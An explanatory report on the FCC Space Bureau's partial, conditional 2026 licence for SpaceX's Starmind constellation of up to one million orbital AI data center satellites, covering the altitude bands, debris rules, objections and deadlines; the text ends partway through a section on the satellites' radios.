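# The FCC's authorization of Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of up to one million AI data center satellites

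## What is Starmind, and what was decided on 25 November 2026?

Starmind is a constellation of up to one million satellites that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to put into low Earth orbit. The satellites would carry artificial intelligence (AI) chips and run them on solar power. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses commercial radio transmitters, approved part of the plan with conditions. The agency's satellite office, the Space Bureau, issued the order to a SpaceX subsidiary, Space Exploration Holdings LLC, and labelled it "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

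Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that the order covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km, but that the Bureau accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting space debris only below 600 km and deferred the rest. SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all of the satellites above 600 km. The Bureau also postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbits around the Sun. (Canales, a satellite-industry analyst who doubts that the project will get past a pilot fleet, used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that asked the FCC to refuse the application.) One million is therefore the maximum, and SpaceX needs more decisions from the Bureau before it could deploy most of those satellites.

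The licence permits SpaceX to launch and operate satellites, but it is not evidence that any Starmind satellite is operating. The public has seen mostly pictures of the hardware. In June 2026, according to the Miami Herald, Musk presented a rendering and specifications of AI1, the first version of the satellite that SpaceX intends to build.

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for what it then called the "SpaceX Orbital Data Center system", according to the FCC (2026) notice that opened the application to public comment. Musk later confirmed that the constellation's name was "Starmind", which SpaceX had filed as a trademark. The FCC calls a single satellite an "orbital compute module", while most other writers use "orbital data center" for any satellite, or linked group of satellites, that processes data in orbit.

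### Data centers, on the ground and in orbit

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network connections that keep them running. Banks, websites and phone apps have depended on data centers for decades, and AI has sharply raised demand for them because it requires so much arithmetic. A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and the computer has to work through a good share of them to produce each word of an answer. Developers do this on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a model can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for months, and serving it to customers then takes more GPUs for as long as people use it. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data center's size depends on power and cooling at least as much as on floor space.

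Each Starmind satellite would be a very small data center. According to SpaceX's *Starmind* web page, the AI1 satellite would be 20 m high with a wingspan of 70 m, slightly more than that of the largest Boeing 747, and would supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. On the ground, one cabinet of recent Nvidia AI chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts. One million satellites would supply an average of 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) put the corresponding number of GPUs at tens of millions, possibly 100 million.

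Solar panels would power the satellites. Radiators would give off their heat as infrared light, since a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away.

### Orbits, shells and laser links

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite at 500 km circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and one at 1,002 km in about 105. In most low orbits, a satellite spends part of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power. At 500 km, the shadow can cover more than a third of the orbit, which is a serious loss for a satellite that runs its computers on solar power.

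A sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of it. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit around the Earth's axis. The rate depends on the altitude and the inclination, which is the angle between the orbit and the equator. At Starmind's altitudes, an inclination of roughly 97 to 99.5 degrees, which takes the satellite almost over the poles, makes the plane turn eastward by 360 degrees a year. As the Earth moves around the Sun, the Sun's direction shifts at the same average rate, so the orbital plane keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year.

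Operators can choose that angle. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, so it follows the line between day and night. Its panels are in sunlight almost all the time, though at the licensed altitudes the Earth's shadow still covers them briefly on each orbit during one season of the year. Other companies are also interested in such orbits. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American, and notes that so many satellites on similar paths raise the risk of collision.

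An orbital shell is a narrow band of altitude in which a group of satellites flies, usually at one inclination. Regulators license large constellations shell by shell. For example, in a January 2026 order on Starlink, SpaceX's existing broadband constellation, the FCC addressed a shell at 475 km and 32 degrees. SpaceX had requested that inclination to suit launches from its site in south Texas. The Starmind order has six combinations of altitude and inclination.

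The satellites would communicate mainly by optical links, laser beams that carry data between satellites. Starlink satellites already use them. The beams can carry a great deal of data, but they are narrow, so each satellite has to aim precisely at another moving satellite that may be thousands of kilometers away. In SpaceX's design, Starmind satellites would pass their results by laser to each other and to Starlink, which would relay them to the ground. Starmind would therefore depend on Starlink for most of its traffic with users.

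### Why SpaceX needs the FCC

Anyone under US jurisdiction needs a licence to transmit by radio, and the FCC grants licences to commercial users. SpaceX needs one because satellite operators use radio for telemetry, tracking and command, which means checking a satellite's condition, locating it and sending it instructions. The radio signals matter most when something has gone wrong, and Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) lists emergency communications as covered by the licence. The optical links alone would not have required an FCC licence, because laser light lies outside the radio spectrum.

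The FCC has built a wider role from its authority over radio. It divides frequencies among operators to prevent interference. It sets dates by which a licensee must have its satellites working, because a company that holds frequencies without using them keeps others out. Since 2004 it has required applicants to explain how they will limit debris. It must also find that a licence serves the public interest. ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reported that the Bureau made that finding for Starmind.

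The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, so SpaceX will need its approval for every rocket that carries Starmind satellites. The Bureau declined to judge whether orbital data centers can make money, according to Canales. It also made no finding on Starmind's effects on the environment and astronomy, which scientists had raised in their objections, because it treated them as outside its authority.

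The order came from the FCC's Space Bureau, whose staff act under authority delegated by the Commission. Some of the coverage has been unclear about who made the decision. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News attributed the approval to "the Trump administration", and FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced it himself.

### One million satellites in proportion

SpaceX already operates by far the largest satellite constellation in history. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), dated 5 June, lists approximately 9,600 Starlink satellites in low Earth orbit. Press accounts from late November put the number at about 11,000, or about two thirds of all active satellites. These round numbers imply a total of about 16,500 active satellites, and a complete Starmind would have about sixty times that many.

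Starmind would also be much larger than the planned Starlink constellation. Smith puts Starlink's eventual size at 42,000 satellites, less than a twentieth of the Starmind total. In January 2026 the Space Bureau raised the number of second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX may fly to 15,000, which SatNews (2026) treated as a major expansion. The Bureau put off a decision on another 14,988 that SpaceX wanted to fly above 600 km. It had therefore already split one SpaceX application at 600 km, the altitude above which it did not accept the Starmind debris plan ten months later.

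The AI1 satellite has a wide wingspan because supplying 120 kilowatts to its chips takes a large area of solar panels. The number of satellites alone therefore understates how much hardware the full plan would put into orbit.

### What the year 2040 means

The licence requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by 25 November 2033, half of the constellation by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040, as Neenan (2026) reported from the order in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. Some accounts present the 2040 deadline as the year in which SpaceX expects to finish. The summary of Radar Digital's article describes deployment as "planned by 2040", although the line under its headline correctly refers to deadlines that run through 2040.

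These dates are outer limits. They are hard to read as a production plan, because a company could meet the first with a single satellite seven years after the decision and leave half a million for the last two years. The FCC sets such dates to stop operators from sitting on frequencies. They are neither a forecast by the agency that SpaceX will build a million satellites nor a promise by SpaceX to do so.

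SpaceX's own timetable starts much earlier. In June 2026 company executives told investors that they were aiming for initial demonstrations by late 2027, according to two people who attended the presentations. Their account appears in Awesome Capital's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026), a blog post that seems to reproduce a news agency's report. In the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the start of deployment "as early as 2028". It is more ambitious on its *Starmind* page, where it plans to produce and deploy thousands of AI satellites "starting as soon as late 2027", using a factory it is building in Bastrop, Texas. If SpaceX meets any of these dates, the first satellites will fly more than four years before the FCC requires one. SpaceX doesn't give a year for the full million in any of these statements.

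They are also statements of intent from a company that was selling shares at the time. In its listing documents, SpaceX called itself "the only company with a commercially viable path" to orbital AI computing at scale. But in the same documents' risk factors, which Robot Today quotes, it warned that its work on orbital computing was at an early stage, relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Lawyers write risk factors to be cautious, so the warning doesn't necessarily mean SpaceX doubted the project, but it is the more exact description of where Starmind stood in the middle of 2026. The licence has since removed a legal obstacle without changing the state of the technology. The dates depend most on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. SpaceX said in the prospectus that any delay in bringing Starship to frequent and reusable flight would delay orbital computing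 too.

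## Why does SpaceX want to put AI computing in orbit?

SpaceX's main argument is that electricity grids on the ground cannot grow fast enough to meet demand from AI. It told the FCC that the satellites would "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI", as Fortune (2026) reported, and has since made the argument about grids most fully in its *S-1/A* (2026), the registration statement for its US share sale. US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. SpaceX wrote that a solar array in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as one on the ground, because it has nearly continuous light, no air in the way and a direct view of the Sun. A satellite also has its own power supply, so its owner doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. SpaceX therefore expects to put each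 new generation of chips to work sooner than its competitors can.

In March 2026, SpaceX added an environmental argument in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objections to its application. It wrote that orbital data centers would need no large sites, put no strain on power grids that still rely on fossil fuels, and use no cooling water. Many data centers on the ground cool their chips by evaporating water. A full comparison would also have to include the effects of rocket launches and of retired satellites burning up in the atmosphere, which SpaceX promised to study.

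The argument about sunlight applies fully to only about half of the constellation. In the sample layout in SpaceX's reply, about 499,000 satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits. Slightly more would fly at an inclination of about 30 degrees and pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. SpaceX told the FCC that some shells would handle "workloads requiring constant compute" and others "peaks in demand". One objection, made in an opinion piece on the news site SpaceWar, is that demand for computing does not follow the line between day and night. That is true, but Starlink could route requests to satellites in sunlight. The more serious problem is that satellites in the shaded orbits would need heavier batteries, or their chips would sit idle part of the time.

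SpaceX also described the constellation as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", a phrase the FCC quoted and explained in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the energy they use. A Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star. The Sun emits about three million billion times as much power as a million AI1 satellites would supply to their chips. In its registration statement, SpaceX connected later steps with a base on the Moon, including an electromagnetic launcher that would throw cargo into space without rockets.

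### Rockets, satellites and AI models in one company

Three days after applying to the FCC, SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. Musk presented orbital computing as the reason for the merger, saying that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). He argued that AI's demand for electricity could not be met on Earth, even in the near term, "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment", according to Capital Brief.

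Buying xAI put most of what an orbital data center needs under one owner. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023. It also mass-produces satellites and runs the laser network that would carry the data centers' traffic, and xAI is a ready customer for the computing. The main thing SpaceX lacks is its own supply of chips, so it relies on Nvidia's. It has agreed with Tesla on a framework for manufacturing chips, in a project named Terafab that Intel later joined. When SpaceX filed its registration statement, the partners had not set a timetable or budget.

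xAI also needed money. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while the business built around Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. In the first three months of 2026, AI took $7.7 billion of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, picked out access to capital as the simplest and most direct effect of the merger.

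The stock market listing followed in June, when SpaceX offered about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, or $75 billion in all, and applied to trade on the Nasdaq. It told investors that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. Orbital computing connects that AI market to SpaceX's world-leading rocket business, so the company had a financial reason to promote the idea regardless of its engineering merits.

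SpaceX is also one of the largest builders of AI data centers on the ground. Its COLOSSUS sites, in and around Memphis, Tennessee, provide about 1 gigawatt of computing power. Matching that in orbit would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent part of that ground capacity, including about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

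The length of this contract is weak evidence that SpaceX does not believe its own timetable for orbit, although a second SpaceWar commentary read it that way. SpaceX is the seller, so if it expected computing from orbit to be cheaper, it would have good reason to tie a customer to its ground capacity for years. Either side can also end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The deal does show that SpaceX can earn a great deal from AI computing without launching anything.

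### Is there a power shortage on the ground?

Where the wait is longest, getting power for a new AI data center takes five to 15 years because of queues for grid connections, slow permits and local opposition, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). Politicians have begun to respond to that opposition. In October 2026 a state senator in Virginia, the world's largest data center market, proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on new data centers, according to the trade magazine DCD.

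Data centers' demand for electricity is also rising quickly. They used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026). *17个月估值11亿美元，一家独角兽的豪赌* (凤凰网, 2026), a profile of the orbital computing company Starcloud, cites the International Energy Agency's forecast of about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is slightly more than Japan uses today. A complete Starmind, supplying 120 gigawatts all year, would deliver about 1,050 terawatt-hours, more than the agency expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030.

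The agency's forecast supports SpaceX's argument that data centers will need much more power. But the agency expected them to more than double their consumption in six years using power from the ground, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the ground cannot meet demand even in the near term. The forecast was published in April 2025, and demand may well have outgrown it since.

SpaceX's building record also counts against that claim. The company brought the first cluster of COLOSSUS into service in 122 days, inside an existing factory building, and the first cluster of COLOSSUS II in 91 days. The industry benchmark it quotes is about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. A rich company that chooses its location well can evidently still open a large data center within months. The shortage affects some regions and developers far more than others, and so far it has delayed construction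 but not stopped it.

Moving data centers to orbit would relieve only some of the physical limits on AI. SpaceX's registration statement lists the main ones as chip manufacturing, data center infrastructure and power generation. Satellites need the same scarce chips as data centers on the ground, and they also need rockets. Space Daily pointed out that a company might get some servers to a launch pad before a rival on the ground receives power, but that a few servers do not replace a very large data center.

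### Answering requests and training models

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, suits separate satellites much better than training, the other main use of AI companies' chips. The application described inference as the purpose of the system, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*, and SpaceX repeated this to investors.

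Inference is easy to divide among satellites. An AI1 satellite would have about enough power to run one cabinet of recent Nvidia chips, and such a cabinet has enough memory for a complete copy of most large models. Each satellite could therefore answer requests without help from any other. Text questions and answers contain very little data, and the journey through space would add perhaps tens of milliseconds to a reply that often takes seconds. If a satellite failed, SpaceX would lose only that satellite's capacity, and it plans to reroute the traffic using the software that already manages the Starlink fleet.

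Training a large model is much harder to spread out. Usually, thousands of chips each process a different part of the data. After every step, which may last only seconds, they must combine their corrections to the model before any can begin the next, so one slow link delays every chip. On the ground, engineers avoid this problem by putting the chips close together and connecting them with very fast cables.

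Google has studied how to reproduce those conditions in orbit. In November 2025 it announced Project Suncatcher, a research program on solar-powered satellites that carry its own AI chips, called TPUs. Google proposed a first cluster of 81 satellites in tight formation about 650 km up, according to Particle.news' *Google Unveils Project Suncatcher to Explore Solar-Powered AI Data Centers in Orbit*. In a laboratory test, a single pair of laser terminals carried 800 gigabits per second in each direction. The satellites would eventually need links of tens of terabits per second, more than ten times as fast, according to the same site's *Google Unveils Project Suncatcher to Build Solar-Powered AI Data Centers in Orbit*.

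In SpaceX's sample layout, some orbits would suit AI training better than others. Each sun-synchronous ring would hold more than 11,000 satellites spaced about 4 km apart, while neighbors in the 30-degree orbits would be about 135 km apart. Laser beams spread as they travel, so very high data rates are harder to achieve over the longer distance. In mid-2026, SpaceX was training its own next model, Grok-5, on the ground at COLOSSUS II.

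### Other projects, and what has flown

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, filed a proposal in March 2026 for Project Sunrise, a network of 51,600 satellites, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. That is about a twentieth of Starmind's maximum. Google also signed a deal in November for Blue Origin to launch Suncatcher satellites, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*.

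Starcloud, a US startup, applied to the FCC in early 2026 for a constellation of up to 88,000 satellites. It raised $170 million in March at a valuation of $1.1 billion. According to ifeng (凤凰网), it plans four generations of satellites, leading to orbital data centers of a gigawatt or more. Cowboy Space Corporation also plans to enter the orbital data center business.

A few small computing satellites are already in orbit. A Chinese rocket launched twelve in May 2025, the first of about 2,800 that the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab plan to deploy. They are meant mainly to process data that satellites collect, such as images of the Earth, so that operators do not have to send all of it to the ground first. This use is more modest than Starmind's, but it clearly benefits from being in orbit because the data is already there.

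Starcloud-1 followed in November 2025. O'Callaghan described it as the size of a small fridge, carrying one advanced Nvidia chip. The next month, Starcloud reported that the satellite had run a version of Gemma, Google's family of small AI models, and had trained a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. The training was possible because the whole model fitted on one chip, so it did not test the fast links between satellites that a large model would need.

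Google launched its first prototype, built with the satellite company Planet, on 1 October 2026 on a SpaceX rocket that carried satellites for several customers (Beals, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, 2026). Google had originally planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to test the chips and the laser links for shared AI work (Via Satellite, *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot*, 2025).

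*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes a message Google received at the end of October as the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. The message was a haiku by the Gemma 4 model, according to *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). TPUs are Google's own type of chip, and Starcloud had already run a model in orbit on an Nvidia chip.

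The satellite carries four TPUs, and Google will spend about a year studying how radiation and extreme temperatures affect them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Google would run them for 15 minutes at a time and then shut them down until they had cooled. An AI1 satellite would have to shed the heat from an average of 120 kilowatts for as long as it stayed in service.

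## How did the application get from filing to approval in ten months?

The FCC took 299 days to decide on Starmind, from SpaceX's application on 30 January 2026 to the order on 25 November. SpaceX had waited two and a half years for a decision on its second-generation Starlink satellites, from May 2020 to December 2022, and the FCC then approved only 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 it wanted. Starmind went faster partly because the Bureau decided before it had a full debris plan for the orbits that would hold most of the satellites. The FCC was also loosening its satellite rules at the time.

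### What SpaceX asked for

The Space Bureau opened the application to public comment on 4 February, five days after SpaceX filed it. According to the FCC notice, SpaceX wanted to place satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, at an inclination of 30 degrees or in sun-synchronous orbits, in shells up to 50 km thick. It also asked to use part of the Ka-band, a range of high radio frequencies common in satellite broadband, on a "non-interference, unprotected basis". This means SpaceX would have to avoid disrupting other authorized users of the band and accept any disruption they caused to its own signals.

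SpaceX used that offer to justify most of the exemptions it requested in its *Waiver Requests* (2026), a part of the application. The first was an exemption from processing rounds. When a company applies for a constellation in low orbit, the FCC normally gives others who want the same frequencies a set period to apply, then considers all the applications together, so that the first applicant can't take the band and leave no room for competitors. SpaceX argued that the FCC could decide on its application alone because a system that gives way to every other user shuts nobody out.

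SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deployment milestones. The existing rule gave a licensee six years to deploy half of its constellation and nine years to deploy all of it, to prevent "warehousing", the holding of unused rights. It requested a waiver of a separate rule requiring a surety bond, a financial guarantee that the licensee will meet its milestones. The milestone waiver mattered far more, because the bond rises from $1 million to $5 million, a trivial sum for a company that offered $75 billion of shares in June.

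The last request concerned Schedule S, the FCC's standard technical form. The form accepts only one fixed set of channels for each radio beam, but SpaceX's satellites would change channels as needed. SpaceX also reported that an apparent software error had kept it from entering the channels for signals sent up to the satellites.

SpaceX could cite the FCC's own October 2025 proposal to drop both the bond and the milestones for systems licensed outside a processing round. In 2026 the FCC adopted an order that rewrote its satellite rules, including those on processing rounds, milestones, bonds and conditional grants. Canales reports that the new rules require no bond from a system like Starmind. SpaceX still has to meet milestones, but they come later. The old rule would have required half of the satellites by November 2032 and all of them by November 2035. The order sets those deadlines at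 2038 and 2040.

### Who objected

The Bureau set deadlines of 6 March for comments and petitions, 16 March for SpaceX's response, and 23 March for replies to that response. Anyone may comment, but a "petition to deny" is a formal request to refuse the licence. Amazon's subsidiary Kuiper Systems, which is building the Amazon Leo broadband constellation, filed one, as did the satellite operator Viasat, the American Astronomical Society, and a private citizen in New York State.

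Members of the public also sent "a large number of informal comments", according to SpaceX, which gave no figure and said it could not answer each one. Many came from astronomers, amateur observers and environmental advocates, who wrote about the brightness of the night sky, pollution from launches and re-entries, and the effects of light on wildlife and human sleep. The Center for Space Environmentalism, a group of researchers and advocates, called the application "the single greatest threat" in its filing of 4 March, according to Inside Outer Space. Other commenters were more measured. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, began its *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) by welcoming the FCC's decision to consult the public. NASA asked for more information about the orbits and the deployment schedule so that it could plan its own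 missions.

SpaceX answered everyone in a single 25-page reply on 16 March. It thanked NASA and the astronomers, but accused Amazon and Viasat of "fearmongering" and asked the FCC to cancel Viasat's own licences. SpaceX's summaries of others' arguments, including its competitors' objections, are not always reliable. It wrote that several commenters, among them the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), wanted the FCC to carry out an environmental review and then deny the application anyway. PEER corrected this in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026), saying that it had made no such demand. The American Astronomical Society (2026) also filed a reply on 23 March.

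### Would the satellites interfere with other radio users?

According to SpaceX, Viasat argued that a million satellites transmitting in the Ka-band would interfere with other systems. SpaceX replied that Viasat had wrongly assumed all of them would transmit continuously, and that each satellite would switch on its radio only when something went wrong with its optical links.

The FCC asked SpaceX how many satellites would use radio at any one time. In a letter of 29 May, SpaceX (2026) replied that "the nominal number" was zero. That is reasonable for working satellites, but a fleet of a million would always include some with faults. If the optical links on one satellite in a thousand were not working at a given moment, 1,000 satellites would need their radios. SpaceX also wanted to use the radio for more than emergency commands. For example, it might send a failing satellite's last AI results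 to the ground before disposing of it.

In the same letter, SpaceX warned that special restrictions on its backup signals could cause it to lose satellites. This is hard to reconcile with its promise to give way to other users, because it would need the backup radio most when it had no other way to control a satellite. The FCC still held SpaceX to the promise. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), SpaceX must avoid interfering with other authorized users and accept interference from them. SpaceX also plans to aim narrow beams at its existing ground stations, which would further limit interference. Judging by these filings, interference was the weakest of the commercial objections.

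WISPA, a trade association of wireless internet providers, and Cambium Networks, a wireless equipment maker, similarly feared that the combined signals of so many satellites would drown out microwave links on the ground in the same band. SpaceX replied that its signals would stay within the FCC's limits on signal strength at the ground. It added that the only such links left in the band date from applications made by June 2000, and that satellite operators have the right to make the links' owners move them.

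### Would SpaceX be claiming orbits that others need?

Amazon argued that SpaceX was engaging in "speculative warehousing" and that a "wall of satellites" would obstruct other companies' launches. Blue Origin wanted the licence to state that SpaceX had no right to any particular orbital shell, but it did not ask the FCC to refuse the application.

SpaceX's main answer was that space is very large. It calculated that the constellation would fill only 0.005% of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between 500 and 2,000 km altitude, based on the total volume of 1-km-wide tubes drawn around each planned orbit. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not settle whether other operators would have enough room, because they need safe paths as well as empty volume. The layout in SpaceX's reply would put about half a million satellites between 686 and 744 km and another half a million between 946 and 1,002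 km. These two belts cover about 8% of the altitude range. A competitor could legally fly there, but it would have to coordinate with SpaceX constantly.

On launches, SpaceX pointed out that it had put up more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously restricting launch times, and had moved some of them out of the way of Amazon's rockets. The full Starmind constellation would be about a hundred times larger, so this record is reassuring for the early years but offers little evidence about the last ones. SpaceX also offered to publish its satellites' predicted positions and to limit the number of orbital planes, leaving gaps for rockets to pass through.

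SpaceX also accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the plan both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition. The two claims are compatible, because a company can discourage competitors by holding a licence it never uses. SpaceX had a better argument on the processing round. In February the FCC had waived the same requirement for some of the frequencies in Amazon's second-generation constellation, although Amazon had not asked for a waiver or offered to give way to other users.

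Amazon was also in a poor position to complain about slow deployment. It had a licence for 3,236 satellites and had launched about 180, by SpaceX's count in March. FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote on X on 11 March, five days after the deadline for petitions, that Amazon should worry about its own shortfall "rather than spending their time and resources filing petitions". The post did not decide the case, but in it the head of the agency publicly rebuked a petitioner whose petition was still pending.

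In June the FCC waived Amazon's 30 July deadline for having 1,616 satellites in orbit, but suspended its spectrum priority until March 2028. SpaceX had opposed the extension (Stan, 2026, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*), so it was asking the FCC to enforce Amazon's milestones while requesting none for Starmind. SpaceX defended this by arguing that Amazon's licence carried priority over other users and Starmind's would not.

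### Was there enough in the application to judge?

In January SpaceX gave the FCC few figures to check. The FCC requires applicants to show that each satellite's chance of hitting a large object is below one in 1,000. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* promised that the company "will assess and limit" this probability. SpaceX also said it would send some retired satellites to disposal orbits, but it had not yet chosen the altitudes of those orbits. Amazon and Viasat therefore had to make their own assumptions about orbits and failure rates. SpaceX then called those assumptions unreasonable. It told the FCC that detailed analyses would follow as the design matured.

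The FCC's staff agreed that the application was incomplete and told SpaceX that it lacked debris information required by the rules. They asked for collision risks, fuel reserves, an explanation of the disposal plans, and the altitude and number of satellites for every shell. SpaceX answered with a letter on 29 May, which changed the application more than any other filing whose contents are described here.

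| | Altitudes | Bands | Bands below 600 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| January application | 500–2,000 km | not fixed | not fixed |
| March reply | 686–1,002 km | 4 | 0 |
| May letter | 550–1,002 km | 6 | 2 |
| November order | 500–1,002 km | 6 | 2 |

The upper limit came down once SpaceX had to name its altitudes. Even the sample layout it filed in March had no shell above 1,002 km, so SpaceX gave up flexibility it had no stated plan to use. The lowest altitude in the May letter is 550 km, but Canales gives 500 km as the order's lower limit. SpaceX had asked for some tolerance around its planned altitudes, which may explain the difference.

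The two new bands below 600 km mattered more. They could hold up to 199,880 satellites, and SpaceX said it would fill them first. It had told the FCC in March that it would start low to find any common faults before sending satellites higher. SpaceX supplied a collision analysis for these bands based on a 3,000 kg satellite. It asked the FCC to approve the satellites above 600 km immediately, on condition that it submit the missing debris information before launching them. The six bands' maximums add up to about 1.2 million satellites, so SpaceX can choose how to distribute the million it asked for.

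In May, SpaceX also requested a waiver of the five-year rule for satellites above 600 km. The rule requires operators to bring satellites in low Earth orbit down into the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX had not requested a waiver in January, but the FCC had pointed out that sending retired satellites to disposal orbits would require one. SpaceX argued that other methods of disposal might be more reliable than letting a satellite sink slowly.

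### From the summer to the order

Opponents kept filing after the deadlines. In July a group of environmental and scientific organizations asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had reviewed their combined environmental effects, as described in Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*. SpaceX also kept writing to the FCC. The rules for this proceeding let interested parties contact officials directly if they disclose it on the public record. The Center for Space Environmentalism's *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026), dated 22 September, answered one such letter. By then the application's title included the name Starmind.

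Eight days later the FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, as Jewett (2026) reported in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

The Bureau issued its order on Wednesday 25 November. The order was only 14 pages long, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026), and it denied the petitions of Kuiper, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The Bureau based its public-interest finding on the prospect that SpaceX would "pioneer emergent technology that advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence" (quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation*). The FCC said it was still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centers and would decide on them "expeditiously".

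## What does the licence allow, and on what conditions?

SpaceX may now deploy Starmind satellites below 600 km, where its plans can fit about a fifth of the constellation. It needs another decision from the Space Bureau to deploy any at higher altitudes. The order (DA 26-1273) also restricts the satellites' radios to backup and emergency use and sets four deadlines between 2033 and 2040. In its news release, the FCC called this the first authorization in US history for a constellation of data centers in space, according to Canales.

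### The altitude bands

According to GeekRadar's report on the order, two of the six bands lie entirely below 600 km and the other four start at 686 km or higher. The maximum numbers in this table come from SpaceX's letter of 29 May, and they add up to more than the million satellites it asked for.

| Altitude | Bands | Maximum satellites | Debris plan | Can SpaceX deploy now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
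| 500–600 km | 2 | 199,880 | Accepted | Yes |
| 686–1,002 km | 4 | About 1 million | Final version still due | No, it needs a licence modification first |

The headline of KGTV's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026) gives the correct maximum, but SpaceX cannot yet deploy that many. If the order kept the numbers in the May letter, SpaceX can deploy just under 200,000 satellites without asking the Bureau again, about 12 times the number of active satellites now in orbit.

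The altitude matters because it affects how long a dead satellite stays in orbit. The trace of air at these heights slows satellites and makes them sink. Below 600 km, a dead satellite usually falls into the atmosphere within years. At 1,000 km it can stay up for centuries, so the operator has to be much surer of removing it while it still works.

SpaceX had asked in May for immediate approval of the upper bands. The Bureau included them in the licence, but SpaceX must submit its final debris plan in an application to modify the licence, and the Bureau can refuse that application. The FCC normally invites public comment on significant modifications, so Amazon, Viasat and the astronomers will probably have another chance to object, this time with a detailed plan to examine.

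The Bureau also deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption from the five-year rule on re-entry. Before SpaceX deploys any satellite that it plans to leave in a disposal orbit or send into orbit around the Sun, it must justify the choice to the Bureau. Otherwise, it must plan for re-entry even from 1,002 km, and each satellite must keep enough propellant for a long descent.

SpaceX said in May that it would begin with the lower bands, and the order gives it good reason to do so. Those bands already contain other satellites, and Boucher points out that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones, whose operators had no formal part in the decision.

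### Why the satellites need radios

The licence allows satellites to transmit to the ground at 18.8 to 19.3 GHz and receive from it at 28.6 to 29.1 GHz. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX can use both ranges only for backup and emergency telemetry, tracking and command, while lasers carry everything else.

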